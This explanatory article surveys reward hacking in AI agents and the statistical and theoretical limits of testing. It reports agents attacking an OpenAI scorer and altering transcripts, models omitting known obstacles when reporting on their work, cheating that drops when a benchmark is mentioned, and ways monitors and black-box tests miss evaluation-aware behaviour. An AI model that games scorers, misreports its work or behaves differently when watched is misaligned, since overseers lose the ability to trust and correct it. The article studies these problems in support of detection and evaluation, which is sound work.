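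The investigators concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than by stealing answers. They based this on the agents' messages and recorded reasoning, including more than a thousand full transcripts. Many of the agents had tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible. These agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached an answer, in addition to the answer itself, and they looked for a general way to deceive it.

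On an impossible task, every output that earns a passing score is a counterexample, because honest work can't earn one. An agent that keeps trying to raise its score therefore has only illegitimate options. The attack is evidence that agents will pursue a score well outside the test environment, causing harm to other people that the score does not measure. It is not a case in which a higher recorded score accompanied worse behaviour, because it produced little that helped deceive the scorer.

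The inquiry was limited because OpenAI could redact non-public information and earlier incidents during training were out of scope. Agents had also altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale. Altered transcripts are a problem for any inquiry of this kind because transcripts are its main evidence.

### Reported rates

Developers now use impossible tasks deliberately to measure reward hacking. Anthropic reported such rates in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the card, gives these percentages of attempts in which the model hacked the task:

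| Model | Coding | Coding, told not to hack | Computer use | Computer use, told not to hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model has the lower rate in every column. However, the coding figures are all multiples of 2.5 per cent and could come from as few as 40 attempts each. If so, the gap between 45.0 and 37.5 per cent could easily be chance. The instruction not to hack had mixed effects, and Opus 4.6 hacked computer-use tasks more often with it than without. Rogero reprints a similar, older result from METR. A model that hacked a task in 80 per cent of runs did so in 95 per cent when asked to use methods the designer had probably intended, and in 70 per cent when told not to reward hack.

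System cards also report changes in behaviour that are harder to express as a rate. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that these two models resembled the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. A user who judged the work by such a report would overrate it.

More recently, the AI security company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports reward hacking rates of 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and controls their conclusions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

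Differences this large probably reflect real differences between the models, but the rates belong to those 25 scenarios. On another benchmark, still in development, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 per cent. The two models tied on Gray Swan's test, and here one cheated three times as often as the other. (peralice calls the results very tentative, and in one scenario Fable 5.2 cheated much less when the prompt mentioned that it was in a benchmark.)

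An average also doesn't show where the cheating happens. Most of Fable 5.2's cheating came from only two of peralice's environments. If Gray Swan weights its scenarios equally, a rate of 0.8 per cent could mean that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats in 20 per cent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Someone whose work resembled that one scenario would then encounter cheating far more often than other users.

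Evidence from ordinary use is scarcer. Rogero cites a study in which Transluce, an AI research organisation, searched transcripts of real coding sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Transluce rated nearly 2 per cent of the transcripts as severe cases. That is closer to a failure rate in deployment than any benchmark figure, but it includes only the cases Transluce's method recognised.

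People often notice a faulty proxy because its effects are strange. In 2026, several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. Rogero recounts that OpenAI traced this to a reward model meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality, which scored outputs that mentioned such creatures higher than similar outputs that didn't. OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on outputs from models trained on those scores, which spread the habit. If the reward model had instead slightly overrated a confident tone, that habit could have spread just as far without anyone looking for a cause, because it is harder to notice than goblins.

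### Recognising reward hacking

In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models recognise reward hacking in other models' work. They combined material from eleven public datasets into 92,761 rows, most of them multiple-choice questions. The main test used 5,021 free-form answers and transcripts from six of the datasets. Without extra training, six models estimated the probability that each answer or transcript contained reward hacking.

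The best detector, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had an AUC of 0.962 and an accuracy of 93 per cent. But on the two datasets in which agents use tools over many turns, the four strongest detectors with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the others, and the share of hacks they caught was 24.7 to 28.4 points lower. These datasets most resemble the work of AI agents in use, so the overall score probably overstates how well the detectors would monitor such agents. Quan and colleagues caution that the datasets also differ in length, subject and labelling, so tool use may not be the cause. They also excluded transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens, including some of the longest agent runs.

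Detectors did best on blatant cases. The four strongest correctly classified 98 to 100 per cent of examples in which a model might rewrite the code that scores it, but only 54 to 72 per cent of those in which it might interfere with the surrounding test system. The second category had at most 43 examples.

A text-based detector can miss reward hacking when the model's written reasoning looks sound. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt contains the correct answer to a mathematics problem, 6, disguised as a problem number. The model answers 5 without this hint, but with it writes a plausible derivation of 6 that never mentions the hint.

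The method uses the model's internals. For each answer, it computes the gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to change to make that answer more likely. To keep this manageable, it uses small modules added to five layers of the network and compresses the result into a short list of numbers, the fingerprint. A clustering algorithm then sorts the fingerprints into two groups. An expert, in the experiments a language model, examines the 16 answers nearest each group's centre and decides which group is the hacking one. The method scores every other answer by which centre its fingerprint is closer to.

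To identify hacks in mathematics and coding, the researchers replaced the correct hint with a wrong one. They counted the model's original answer as a hack if the model now failed, and as honest if it still answered correctly. This is a much firmer basis than reading the model's reasoning. For a set of multiple-choice logic questions, where lucky guesses were a problem, they used GPT-5 as the judge.

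Gradient fingerprints scored around 80 per cent on F1, a measure that combines the share of hacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. If the two shares are equal, a score of 80 per cent means the detector misses one hack in five. A language model reading the text scored about 40 per cent on the logic questions and 10 per cent on code. Another method, which cuts the reasoning short to see whether the model can already answer, scored about 60 per cent on both.

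The method became less accurate when more than 90 per cent of answers were hacks, because the clustering tends to produce groups of similar size. Its accuracy might also fall when hacks are rare, which is the case a monitor usually faces. The method requires access to the model's parameters, which outside users of commercial systems rarely have. The mathematics and coding results also have the same limits as any test with planted exploits.

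### Cases nobody noticed

Confirmed cases show that divergence occurs in practice, but turning them into a failure rate requires knowing how many hacks the detector missed and how many honest sessions it wrongly flagged. Let f be the share of sessions that a monitor flags, t the share of hacks it catches and b the share of honest sessions it flags by mistake. The true share of sessions with hacking is then

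(f − b) / (t − b).

Suppose a monitor flags 5 per cent of sessions and catches 90 per cent of hacks. If its false-positive rate, b, is 3.5 per cent, as for Qwen 3.5 Flash in RH-Detect, the true share of sessions with hacks is about 1.7 per cent. If b is 2.2 per cent, the lowest rate among the six detectors, the true share is 3.2 per cent. If b is 5 per cent, there may be no hacking. If b is 3.5 per cent but the monitor catches only 65 per cent of hacks, the true share is 2.4 per cent.

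Nobody can measure t directly in ordinary use, because that would require a complete list of the hacks, and detection datasets contain only those that someone planted or recognised. A person reviewing flagged runs may also dismiss a real hack. When peralice first skimmed Fable 5.2's flagged runs, the model's account of its work was so convincing that the graders seemed to be wrong. A closer reading showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code.

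A falling count of detected cases is hard to interpret. If a model hacks in 100 sessions and a monitor catches half, the count is 50. A later count of 20 could mean that the model now hacks in 40 sessions and the monitor still catches half, or that the model still hacks in 100 and the monitor now catches a fifth. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because training might have taught that model to evade detection.

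One partial remedy is to run two different detectors on the same sessions. Suppose one finds 40 hacks and the other finds 50, with 20 found by both. The second detector caught half of what the first found, so if the two work independently, it probably caught half of all the hacks, which puts the total at about 100. Together they found 70, so about 30 remain undetected. But it is hard to make detectors independent. Two monitors that read the same misleading transcript will tend to miss the same hacks, so the estimate will be too low.

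## What a run of passed tests can establish

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *The Humble Programmer* (1972) that testing can show the presence of bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate" for showing their absence. This holds whenever a claim covers more cases than anyone tests. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function accepts only finitely many inputs, testing all of them does prove it correct, just as comparing all 28 pairs of plans settled the question for the cleaning robot. A language model accepts far too many prompts to test them all, so the next one may always fail.

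Dijkstra's remark is about the universal claim that a system never fails. A designer often needs only a weaker claim about a rate, such as that the system fails in fewer than one use in 1,000, and a finite sample can support that.

### The rule of three

Suppose each use of a system fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for p:

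(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not seen a particular complication, if they have treated more than 30 patients. For 30 patients, the rule gives 10 per cent and the exact answer is 9.5 per cent. With thousands of tests, the difference is negligible.

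After 10,000 passes, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03 per cent, or about 300 failures in a million uses. That figure is pessimistic, since a system that bad would pass 10,000 tests in a row only 5 per cent of the time, and the same record is compatible with no failures. Lowering the bound to one expected failure in a million uses takes 3 million passes. A 95 per cent chance of no failure in those million uses requires a failure rate of at most about one in 20 million, and showing that takes about 58 million passes.

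*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule's pessimism builds up when people combine several bounds. Suppose an agent's task has ten steps and each step passes 1,000 tests. The rule puts an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on each step's failure rate, and adding the ten bounds gives 3 per cent for the task. But ten steps that each failed 0.3 per cent of the time would almost never pass all 10,000 tests. If the tester treats the tests as one record, the bound on the sum of the ten rates is 0.3 per cent.

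Comparing one system's upper bound with another's average failure rate can also mislead. If system A passes all 300 tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 per cent. If system B fails 3 of 600 tests, its average failure rate is 0.5 per cent, so it may look safer. But B's upper bound is about 1.3 per cent, which is worse than A's.

### Failures too rare to test for

The number of passes needed to demonstrate a failure rate is inversely proportional to that rate, so very low rates are impossible to demonstrate in practice. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets it runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or over a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still mean an average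 wait of 114 years for the first failure.

Requirements like this have a practical basis. At a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has roughly a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

Butler and Finelli examined two ways of reducing the amount of testing needed, and neither worked. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first fix and 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the twenty-third bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The common bugs show up first, and the rest take longer and longer to appear. Littlewood and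 Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error about once every 5,000 years of running.

The other approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testing also can't establish independence at the level required. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure.

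Littlewood and Strigini also put the problem in terms of what an observer should believe. They model an observer who starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate and then sees the system run for t hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that it runs for another u hours without failing is

t / (t + u).

So a system that has run for a given number of hours without failing has an even chance of running that long again. Likewise, a system that has passed 10,000 tests has an even chance of getting through its next 10,000 uses without a failure, but only about a 1 per cent chance of getting through the next million.

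These figures depend on the observer's starting beliefs, and for rare failures those beliefs matter more than the tests. Suppose a designer thinks a system is equally likely to never fail or to fail once in 100,000 uses. The chance of it passing 10,000 tests in a row is 100 per cent in the first case and about 90 per cent in the second. After 10,000 passes, the designer's confidence that the system never fails should rise from 50 per cent to only about 52 per cent.

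The limit on what testing can show varies by system. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for their requirement is over a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but 16 days for one that receives one input a month. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject the fixed numerical limit that readers had attributed to them. They say that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available, and that cheaper computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test software and the judge can be trusted, rather than whether enough tests can be run.

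### What the bound assumes

The rule of three applies only if the tests come from the conditions of use, the system stays the same, the judge recognises failures, and nobody has tuned the system on the test set. Further optimisation can undermine all four assumptions.

Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs a system receives in use, and note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Training a policy changes the inputs its reward model receives. A run of 10,000 clean tests is compatible with a flaw in 0.03 per cent of the starting policy's answers. If flawed answers score 10β above the rest, exponential reweighting could raise their share to about 87 per cent, so the designer needs a new bound for the trained policy.

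A developer can count passes from earlier versions of a model only if there is reason to think that no later version is worse. Suppose a developer tests ten successive versions 1,000 times each, with no failures. The latest version has only 1,000 passes of its own, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3 per cent, not the 0.03 per cent that 10,000 passes would give. Training changes far more of a system than a typical bug fix does, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a bug fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much harm it does. They add that the only way to regain confidence seems to be a long run without failures after the fix.

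An unreliable judge weakens the bound. If the judge catches a share c of failures, each test records a failure with probability cp, so the upper bound on p becomes 3/(cn). After 10,000 recorded passes, a million uses could produce up to about 600 failures if the judge catches half of them, and up to about 6,000 if it catches one in twenty. If the judge catches none, the passes set no bound on p. Optimising for the judge's approval rewards the failures it misses, so c tends to fall as training proceeds. A designer who measured c on the starting policy's failures would therefore overestimate c for the trained policy.

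Tuning on the test set does the most damage when developers can see which tests failed. Suppose a model fails on 0.3 per cent of inputs, including 30 of the 10,000 in the test set. A developer who adds a special rule for each of the 30 gets a perfect score. The model still fails about 3,000 times in a million uses, ten times the upper bound given by the rule of three. Training on the test items can have the same effect if the model memorises the answers.

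If developers learn only whether each version passed the whole set, reuse costs much less. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions, all with a failure rate of 0.03 per cent, and keeps the first that passes all 10,000 tests. Each version has a 5 per cent chance of passing, but if the versions fail on different inputs, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent. To correct for this, the developer can divide the 5 per cent by the number of versions, k, which changes the upper bound to

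log(k / 0.05) / n.

For 20 versions this is about 6/n, and for 1,000 versions about 10/n. The correction works even if the developer designs each version after seeing the last one fail, as long as the only feedback is pass or fail and the developer stops at the first pass. If the feedback is more detailed, the simplest remedy is a fresh test set that nobody uses until the system is final.

### When testing and use differ

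A system can fail often in use because of a condition that rarely comes up in testing. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data include very little snow and whose owner lives where it snows constantly. The condition might also be that the system recognizes it is no longer being tested.

Srivastava calls such a condition a trigger. It has probability at most ε in testing and at least δ in use. The average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, differs by L between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it. The tester sees only outputs and has to estimate the average loss in use. There are two possible models, a safe one and an unsafe one that behaves identically whenever the trigger is absent.

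The chance that m random tests include no trigger is at least (1 − ε)ᵐ. When that happens, the tester sees the same thing from both models and has to give the same estimate for both. Their true losses in use are at least δL apart, so the estimate must be wrong by at least δL/2 for one of them. If each model is equally likely, the estimate is on the wrong side at least half the time. Multiplying these terms gives Srivastava's bound for a passive tester, meaning one who draws tests at random. Whatever method the tester uses, the expected error for the worse of the two models is at least

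(δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ.

If ε = 0.00001, m = 10,000, δ = 0.5 and L = 1, the chance of missing the trigger is about 0.90, so the unavoidable expected error is at least 0.125 × 0.90, or about 0.11. The unsafe model fails 500,000 times in a million uses, while the upper bound from the rule of three would have been about 300. That bound is still correct for the test conditions, where the unsafe model fails once in 100,000 tests.

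The 0.11 figure is an underestimate. After a clean run, the tester's best guess is a loss of about 0.24, roughly halfway between the two models' losses. The expected error is then about 0.24 whichever model is the real one.

More tests eventually help, but only once their number is comparable to 1/ε:

| Tests | Chance that none includes the trigger | Srivastava's bound on expected error |
|---|---|---|
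| 10,000 | 90% | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | 37% | 0.046 |
| 300,000 | 5% | 0.006 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.000006 |

The row for 300,000 tests comes from using the rule of three in reverse. About 3/ε tests are needed for a 95 per cent chance of meeting the trigger at least once.

A tester might hope to do better by choosing each input in the light of earlier results. Srivastava shows that this need not help. If a suitable random function picks the trigger inputs, every new input has the same chance ε of being one, however cleverly the tester chooses it. The expected error for such an adaptive tester is at least

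(εL/4) × (1 − mε).

With the same numbers, this is only about 0.000002, because a trigger set picked at random is on average as rare in use as in testing. The result shows that clever searching does not help find some triggers, but not that an adaptive tester would miss one that is common in use. A tester who thinks of snow can test in snow, and guided search can find many failures that random sampling would miss.

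Under standard but unproven assumptions, Srivastava uses cryptography to construct a model that is unsafe on every input in use. Yet no efficient tester can tell it from a safe model without either a secret key or the ability to compute the model's internal trigger function.

### Looking inside the system

With white-box access, a tester may be able to detect the trigger condition inside the system without waiting for a failure. Srivastava considers a probe, a detector that uses the system's internals to identify whether the condition is present. Its quality γ is the share of triggering inputs it detects plus the share of other inputs it correctly clears, minus 1. A perfect probe has γ = 1, and guessing gives 0. The tester corrects the share of flagged inputs for the probe's errors, as with a monitor's flags in ordinary use.

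To estimate the average loss in use to within e, with a probability of at most η of missing by more, Srivastava's theorem asks for

18/(γ²e²) × log(12/η)

samples from use and the same number from testing. With γ = 0.8 and both e and η at 0.05, that is about 62,000 of each.

The proof's weak point is that it treats every test sample as informative about the loss when the trigger is present. If the trigger occurs once in 100,000 tests, 62,000 tests will usually contain no example of it. The tester would then need other evidence of what the system does when the trigger is present.

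The theorem also requires random samples from use. A tester who can score those samples can meet the same accuracy target without a probe, by averaging the loss over about 740 of them (Hoeffding's inequality). Most of the improvement over black-box testing therefore comes from having samples from use rather than from looking inside the system. A probe is more valuable when nobody can reliably score the system's behaviour in use, or when the aim is to find the trigger before release.

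If samples from use are unavailable, the tester can sometimes limit how much the test conditions differ from those in use. Srivastava notes that if the test distribution is within total variation distance τ of the distribution in use, the average loss changes by at most τL. Even a small uncertainty about the conditions can outweigh the sampling error from 10,000 tests. With τ = 0.01 and L = 1, a million uses could produce 10,000 failures on top of the 300 that the rule of three allows.

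### Feedback that misleads in a few contexts

Rare situations also limit what a system can learn from human feedback. In the working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) considers a learner that asks people which of two actions is better. The feedback has a systematic bias in a small share *a* of contexts. Two reward functions disagree about the best action in these contexts but agree in all others. Contexts arrive at random, and the learner decides whether to ask about each one, up to a limit of *n* questions.

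Let G be the value lost by following the wrong reward function, and let b be the size of the bias, so that people favour the better action with probability ½ + b if one reward function is true and ½ − b if the other is. Gaikwad proves that, for the worse of the two cases, the learner's expected loss is at least

(G/4) × exp(−n × a × κ), where κ = 4b × artanh(2b).

If one context in 1,000 is biased and b is 0.1, then κ is about 0.081. After 10,000 questions, the expected loss is still at least 11 per cent of G, because the learner has seen only about ten biased contexts and each answer there was barely better than a coin toss.

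Under Gaikwad's definition of the feedback, the loss does not disappear with enough questions, although the formula suggests that it does. Suppose there are two actions, A and B. If A is better, people choose A with probability ½ + b. If B is better, they choose B with probability ½ − b, so they again choose A with probability ½ + b. The answers have the same probabilities in both cases, so no number of questions can reveal which action is better. The lower bound is still valid, but it understates the problem. Its decay with n describes a milder case, in which the two reward functions lead to different answer probabilities and the learner has too few answers to tell them apart.

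### Worst cases and ordinary systems

The bounds of Srivastava and Gaikwad are worst-case results. They show that any method of estimation or learning would fail on some possible system or reward function. This rules out assurance based on black-box tests with no other assumptions. The bounds don't show that the system being tested is such a case, and Srivastava says that typical trained models need not contain hidden triggers.

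Testing remains very good at finding common failures. If a system fails once in 1,000 uses and the tests are drawn from the conditions of use, a run of 10,000 tests will miss the failure only about once in 22,000 runs. A tester can also compare two versions on the same inputs, or show that a repair worked on the cases it was meant for, without claiming anything about failures that occur once in a million uses.

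Knowledge of the system can make up for part of what random tests miss. If a carmaker knows that snow is rare in its data but common for some customers, it can run 3,000 tests in snow. If the car passes all of them, the upper bound on its failure rate in snow is 0.1 per cent, however rarely it snowed in the original tests. For a customer who also drives in fog, the carmaker needs more tests or a reason to believe that fog makes no difference.

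## Limits from indistinguishable objectives and undecidability

A carmaker can lower its bound on failures in snow by running more tests in snow, but more data of the same kind doesn't answer every question. Two objectives may fit every possible test result equally well, so no number of tests can distinguish them. A tester may also have a system's complete program and still lack a general method for working out what it will do.

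### Many rewards for one behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The value of a state is the expected return from following the policy from there. When rewards depend only on the state, the policy is optimal if, in every state, its action leads to next states whose average value is at least as high as for any other action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Oh) derives this condition from the standard equation for optimal policies. A reward of zero everywhere meets the condition because every state then has a value of zero, which makes every policy optimal.

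Suppose a robot can move between a hall, a workshop and a charging dock in one step, and it always goes to the dock and stays there. If each step in these rooms earns h, w and d respectively, this behavior is optimal exactly when d ≥ h and d ≥ w. Rewards (h, w, d) of (0, 1, 2), (1, 0, 2), (−1000, 1, 2) and (0, 0, 0) all meet this condition. An observer can't choose among them by watching more trips to the dock, because the trips are optimal under all four.

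Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding potential shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. But the rewards (0, 1, 2) and (1, 0, 2) rank the hall and the workshop in opposite orders, which would matter if someone removed the dock.

The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that Ng and Russell chose among the functions that fit by adding a penalty that favours those with non-zero rewards in only a few states. Something has to offset this penalty, because on its own it would favour the all-zero function. The penalty is also only an assumption about which rewards are plausible, whereas watching the robot after the dock has gone would give evidence.

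The same problem arises when a designer collects human judgements. If two possible objectives agree on every pair of answers the judges have ranked, the rankings can't show which one the designer intends. A proxy that matches all the rankings may track one objective and not the other.

### Policies that respond to the test

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, applies similar reasoning to tests of AI systems. An evaluation regime is a finite protocol that determines which interactions a tester can observe and the probability of each possible set of results. A hypothesis, which could be a reward function or a set of rules, specifies how the system would behave in every possible interaction, tested or not. Two hypotheses are behaviourally equivalent under a regime if they give every possible set of results the same probability. The indistinguishability set contains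 all the hypotheses that are equivalent to the true one.

A policy is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a signal that carries information about the regime. The signal could be as simple as a prompt format typical of tests. It need not reveal the test with certainty, and the system need not understand what a test is. In one scenario, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated much less when the prompt mentioned a benchmark, so the model seems to have been evaluation-aware there.

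Santos-Grueiro's theorem has three assumptions:

- The tester observes only a finite set of interactions.
- Some of the possible hypotheses have policies that respond to the signal.
- Two hypotheses lead to identical behaviour throughout the tested interactions, for every signal that can occur there, and to different behaviour elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, no behavioural test within the regime can distinguish the two hypotheses. The probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of the tester's inputs and the system's actions, averaged over the signal. Every factor has the same value under both hypotheses, so each transcript has the same probability under both. Passing such a test therefore shows only that the system's policy belongs to a class of policies that would all pass.

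The third assumption contains most of the conclusion, and the proof doesn't need the second. Two policies that ignore the signal and differ on one untested prompt are also indistinguishable. Evaluation awareness matters because it can make the undetected difference much larger. If a system ignores the signal and its testers draw prompts from real use, the sampling bounds of the previous section limit how often it fails in use. If the system responds to the signal, it may answer the same prompt well in a test and badly in use, so those bounds no longer apply. In Srivastava's terms, the trigger then has probability zero in testing, and more tests don't reduce the unavoidable error.

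In a simulation by Santos-Grueiro, an agent has to cross a bridge over lava. The bridge has guardrails in all the test layouts but in only half of those that represent real use. One agent is always careful, while another is careful only when it sees guardrails and otherwise takes a dangerous shortcut. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 9 times and the second 8 times. In the layouts that represent real use, the first failed in 0.024 per cent of runs and the second in 48.4 per cent. Ten runs of the second agent in those layouts would have had a more than 99 per cent chance of including a failure.

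Santos-Grueiro reports that a small language model can learn a policy that reacts to signs of a test. This responds to the objection that training should tend to avoid such policies because they are more complicated than ones that don't react. However, it doesn't show how often such a policy arises when nobody intends it.

According to Santos-Grueiro, behavioural tests can find real failures, and within their regime they give valid estimates of performance. The mistake is to extend those estimates to behaviour outside it. He does not claim that good behaviour implies deception, and he notes that the problem could disappear for systems too simple to respond to context.

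His definition of verification is stricter than a designer needs. Under it, a hypothesis is verifiable only if no other hypothesis leads to the same results. If the hypotheses are reward functions and the agent acts optimally, none is verifiable even when the tester sees everything, because doubling the rewards never changes which behaviour is optimal. A designer only needs every hypothesis that remains in the indistinguishability set to lead to acceptable behaviour in use.

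### Evidence from outside the regime

One way to narrow the set is to make tests look more like real use. Let I be the information that a system's observations carry about whether it is in a test or in use, measured in nats (the unit based on natural logarithms). Santos-Grueiro proves that if the two settings are equally likely, the total variation distance between behaviour in tests and behaviour in use is at most

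√(2I).

Suppose a system can identify its setting only from a yes-or-no cue that is right 55 per cent of the time. Then I is about 0.005 and the bound is 0.1, so a system that never fails in tests could still fail in up to 10 per cent of uses. If the cue is right 50.05 per cent of the time, the bound is 0.1 per cent, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. Even a very faint cue can therefore allow more failures than one would expect from a long run of clean tests.

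A designer can look for such a signal by training a classifier to separate test prompts from real ones. If the classifier succeeds, a usable signal exists, but failure doesn't rule one out, because the system under test may be better at detecting the difference.

Testers can also run the same task with and without a suspected cue, much as researchers moved the coin in CoinRun. In the bridge example, removing the guardrails from a few layouts would have exposed the second agent's reliance on them.

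Observing the system in use covers the setting that the designer cares about, but lets some failures happen. If reviewers choose at random from sessions that have already ended, the usual sampling bounds apply again under their usual assumptions, because the system can't behave differently in sessions that nobody has yet chosen.

Testers can get further evidence by recording agents' internal states along with their actions. The two agents on the bridge behave almost identically in tests, but one uses the density of guardrails to choose its route. Their internal states may differ even where their actions match. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that current methods of inspecting models are good enough for firm guarantees. A difference in internal states is also not necessarily a fault, since two equally careful agents can work in different ways. The tester has to find out what the difference would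 lead to outside the test.

In principle, a tester with full access to a model lacks no evidence about its behaviour, because the parameters and the code that runs them determine its response to every input, or the probabilities of its responses if it is randomised. The remaining problem is to compute from the program whether any input leads to a failure.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

A property of programs is decidable if some algorithm can correctly determine, in finite time, whether any given program has it. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, states that no non-trivial semantic property is decidable. A property is semantic if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Never gives a harmful answer" is a non-trivial semantic property, once "harmful" is defined precisely.

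Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the theorem to AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They assume a judge function J that returns true or false for any input and output, and call a model aligned if J returns true for its output on every input. It follows that no algorithm can decide, for every possible model, whether it is aligned.

They explain the result with an adversarial program. Suppose someone claims to have a verifier V that is right about every program. An opponent can write a program that runs V on the program's own code. If the verdict is "aligned", the program gives an output that J rejects. If the verdict is "misaligned", it gives only outputs that J approves, so V is wrong about this program either way.

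The program that defeats V contains a copy of V, so the argument doesn't show that V would be wrong about a chatbot that nobody built to contradict it. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, stresses that Rice's theorem is about deciding a property for every program, not for any particular one. For example, we can tell that a program that ignores its input and always prints "yes" will never print "no".

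The theorem also allows a verifier that sometimes returns "don't know" but is right whenever it gives a definite answer. A designer who deploys only systems the verifier approves will have to reject some safe ones, but that may be acceptable.

Fox goes further and argues that Rice's theorem may not apply to some of the traits people want from machines. A self-driving bus that finds the right manoeuvre too late has not acted well, so acting well depends partly on speed. Two programs with identical outputs can differ in speed, so the trait isn't semantic. Fox makes a similar argument about containment. A contained machine must not leak secret information even while it computes, for instance by briefly writing it to memory that an observer can read, and two programs with identical outputs can differ in this too. He therefore disputes the claim by Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) that containment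 is undecidable. He regards the question as open, since a trait that isn't semantic can still be undecidable.

### Bounded systems and verified parts

Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory and inputs of any length. If a model instead always finishes and takes inputs of L bits, it has only 2^L possible inputs, so a tester could try them all and apply J to each output. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^94 possible prompts of just 20 tokens, far too many to test.

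Melo and colleagues propose building systems from verified parts instead of trying to verify a finished model. They start with a finite set of models that provably have a desired property and operations that provably preserve it. Any model built from that set using those operations also has the property. For example, each layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation, so any finite stack of layers is guaranteed to halt.

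Loops can break this guarantee. An agent that keeps calling a language model until the model produces a stop signal may run forever, even though every call halts. A counter that ends the run after a fixed number of steps restores the guarantee. In a later version of the paper, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo and colleagues suggest that a limit on the order of 2^80 is tractable. A million computers, each checking a billion cases a second, would take about 38 years to check that many.

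They also claim that a system's alignment becomes decidable once the system is certain to halt, but this requires a limit on the length of inputs as well. Suppose a program, given a prompt of n characters, runs some other program for n steps, then gives a harmful answer if the other program has finished and a harmless one otherwise. It always halts, and quickly, but it is harmless on every prompt only if the other program never finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it finishes, so no algorithm can decide for every program of this kind whether it is harmless. Since these programs are also fast, adding Fox's requirement of speed does not always make a trait decidable.

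Melo and colleagues suggest another way to make a system stop, by subtracting a penalty that grows with running time until it exceeds any possible reward. Unlike a counter, this works only if the system maximises the reward it is given, which is something a designer would want to verify.

For alignment itself, Melo and colleagues propose a filter. J checks each output, and the system replaces any output that J rejects with one that J accepts. If J and the model both halt, the filtered system is certain to satisfy J. But J may be a proxy, such as a reward model with a pass mark. The filter then lets through every bad answer that scores above the mark, so the proof guarantees a passing proxy score but not that the answer meets the intended objective. They acknowledge that defining J is the main practical difficulty, and that a guarantee of halting doesn't by itself make a system aligned.

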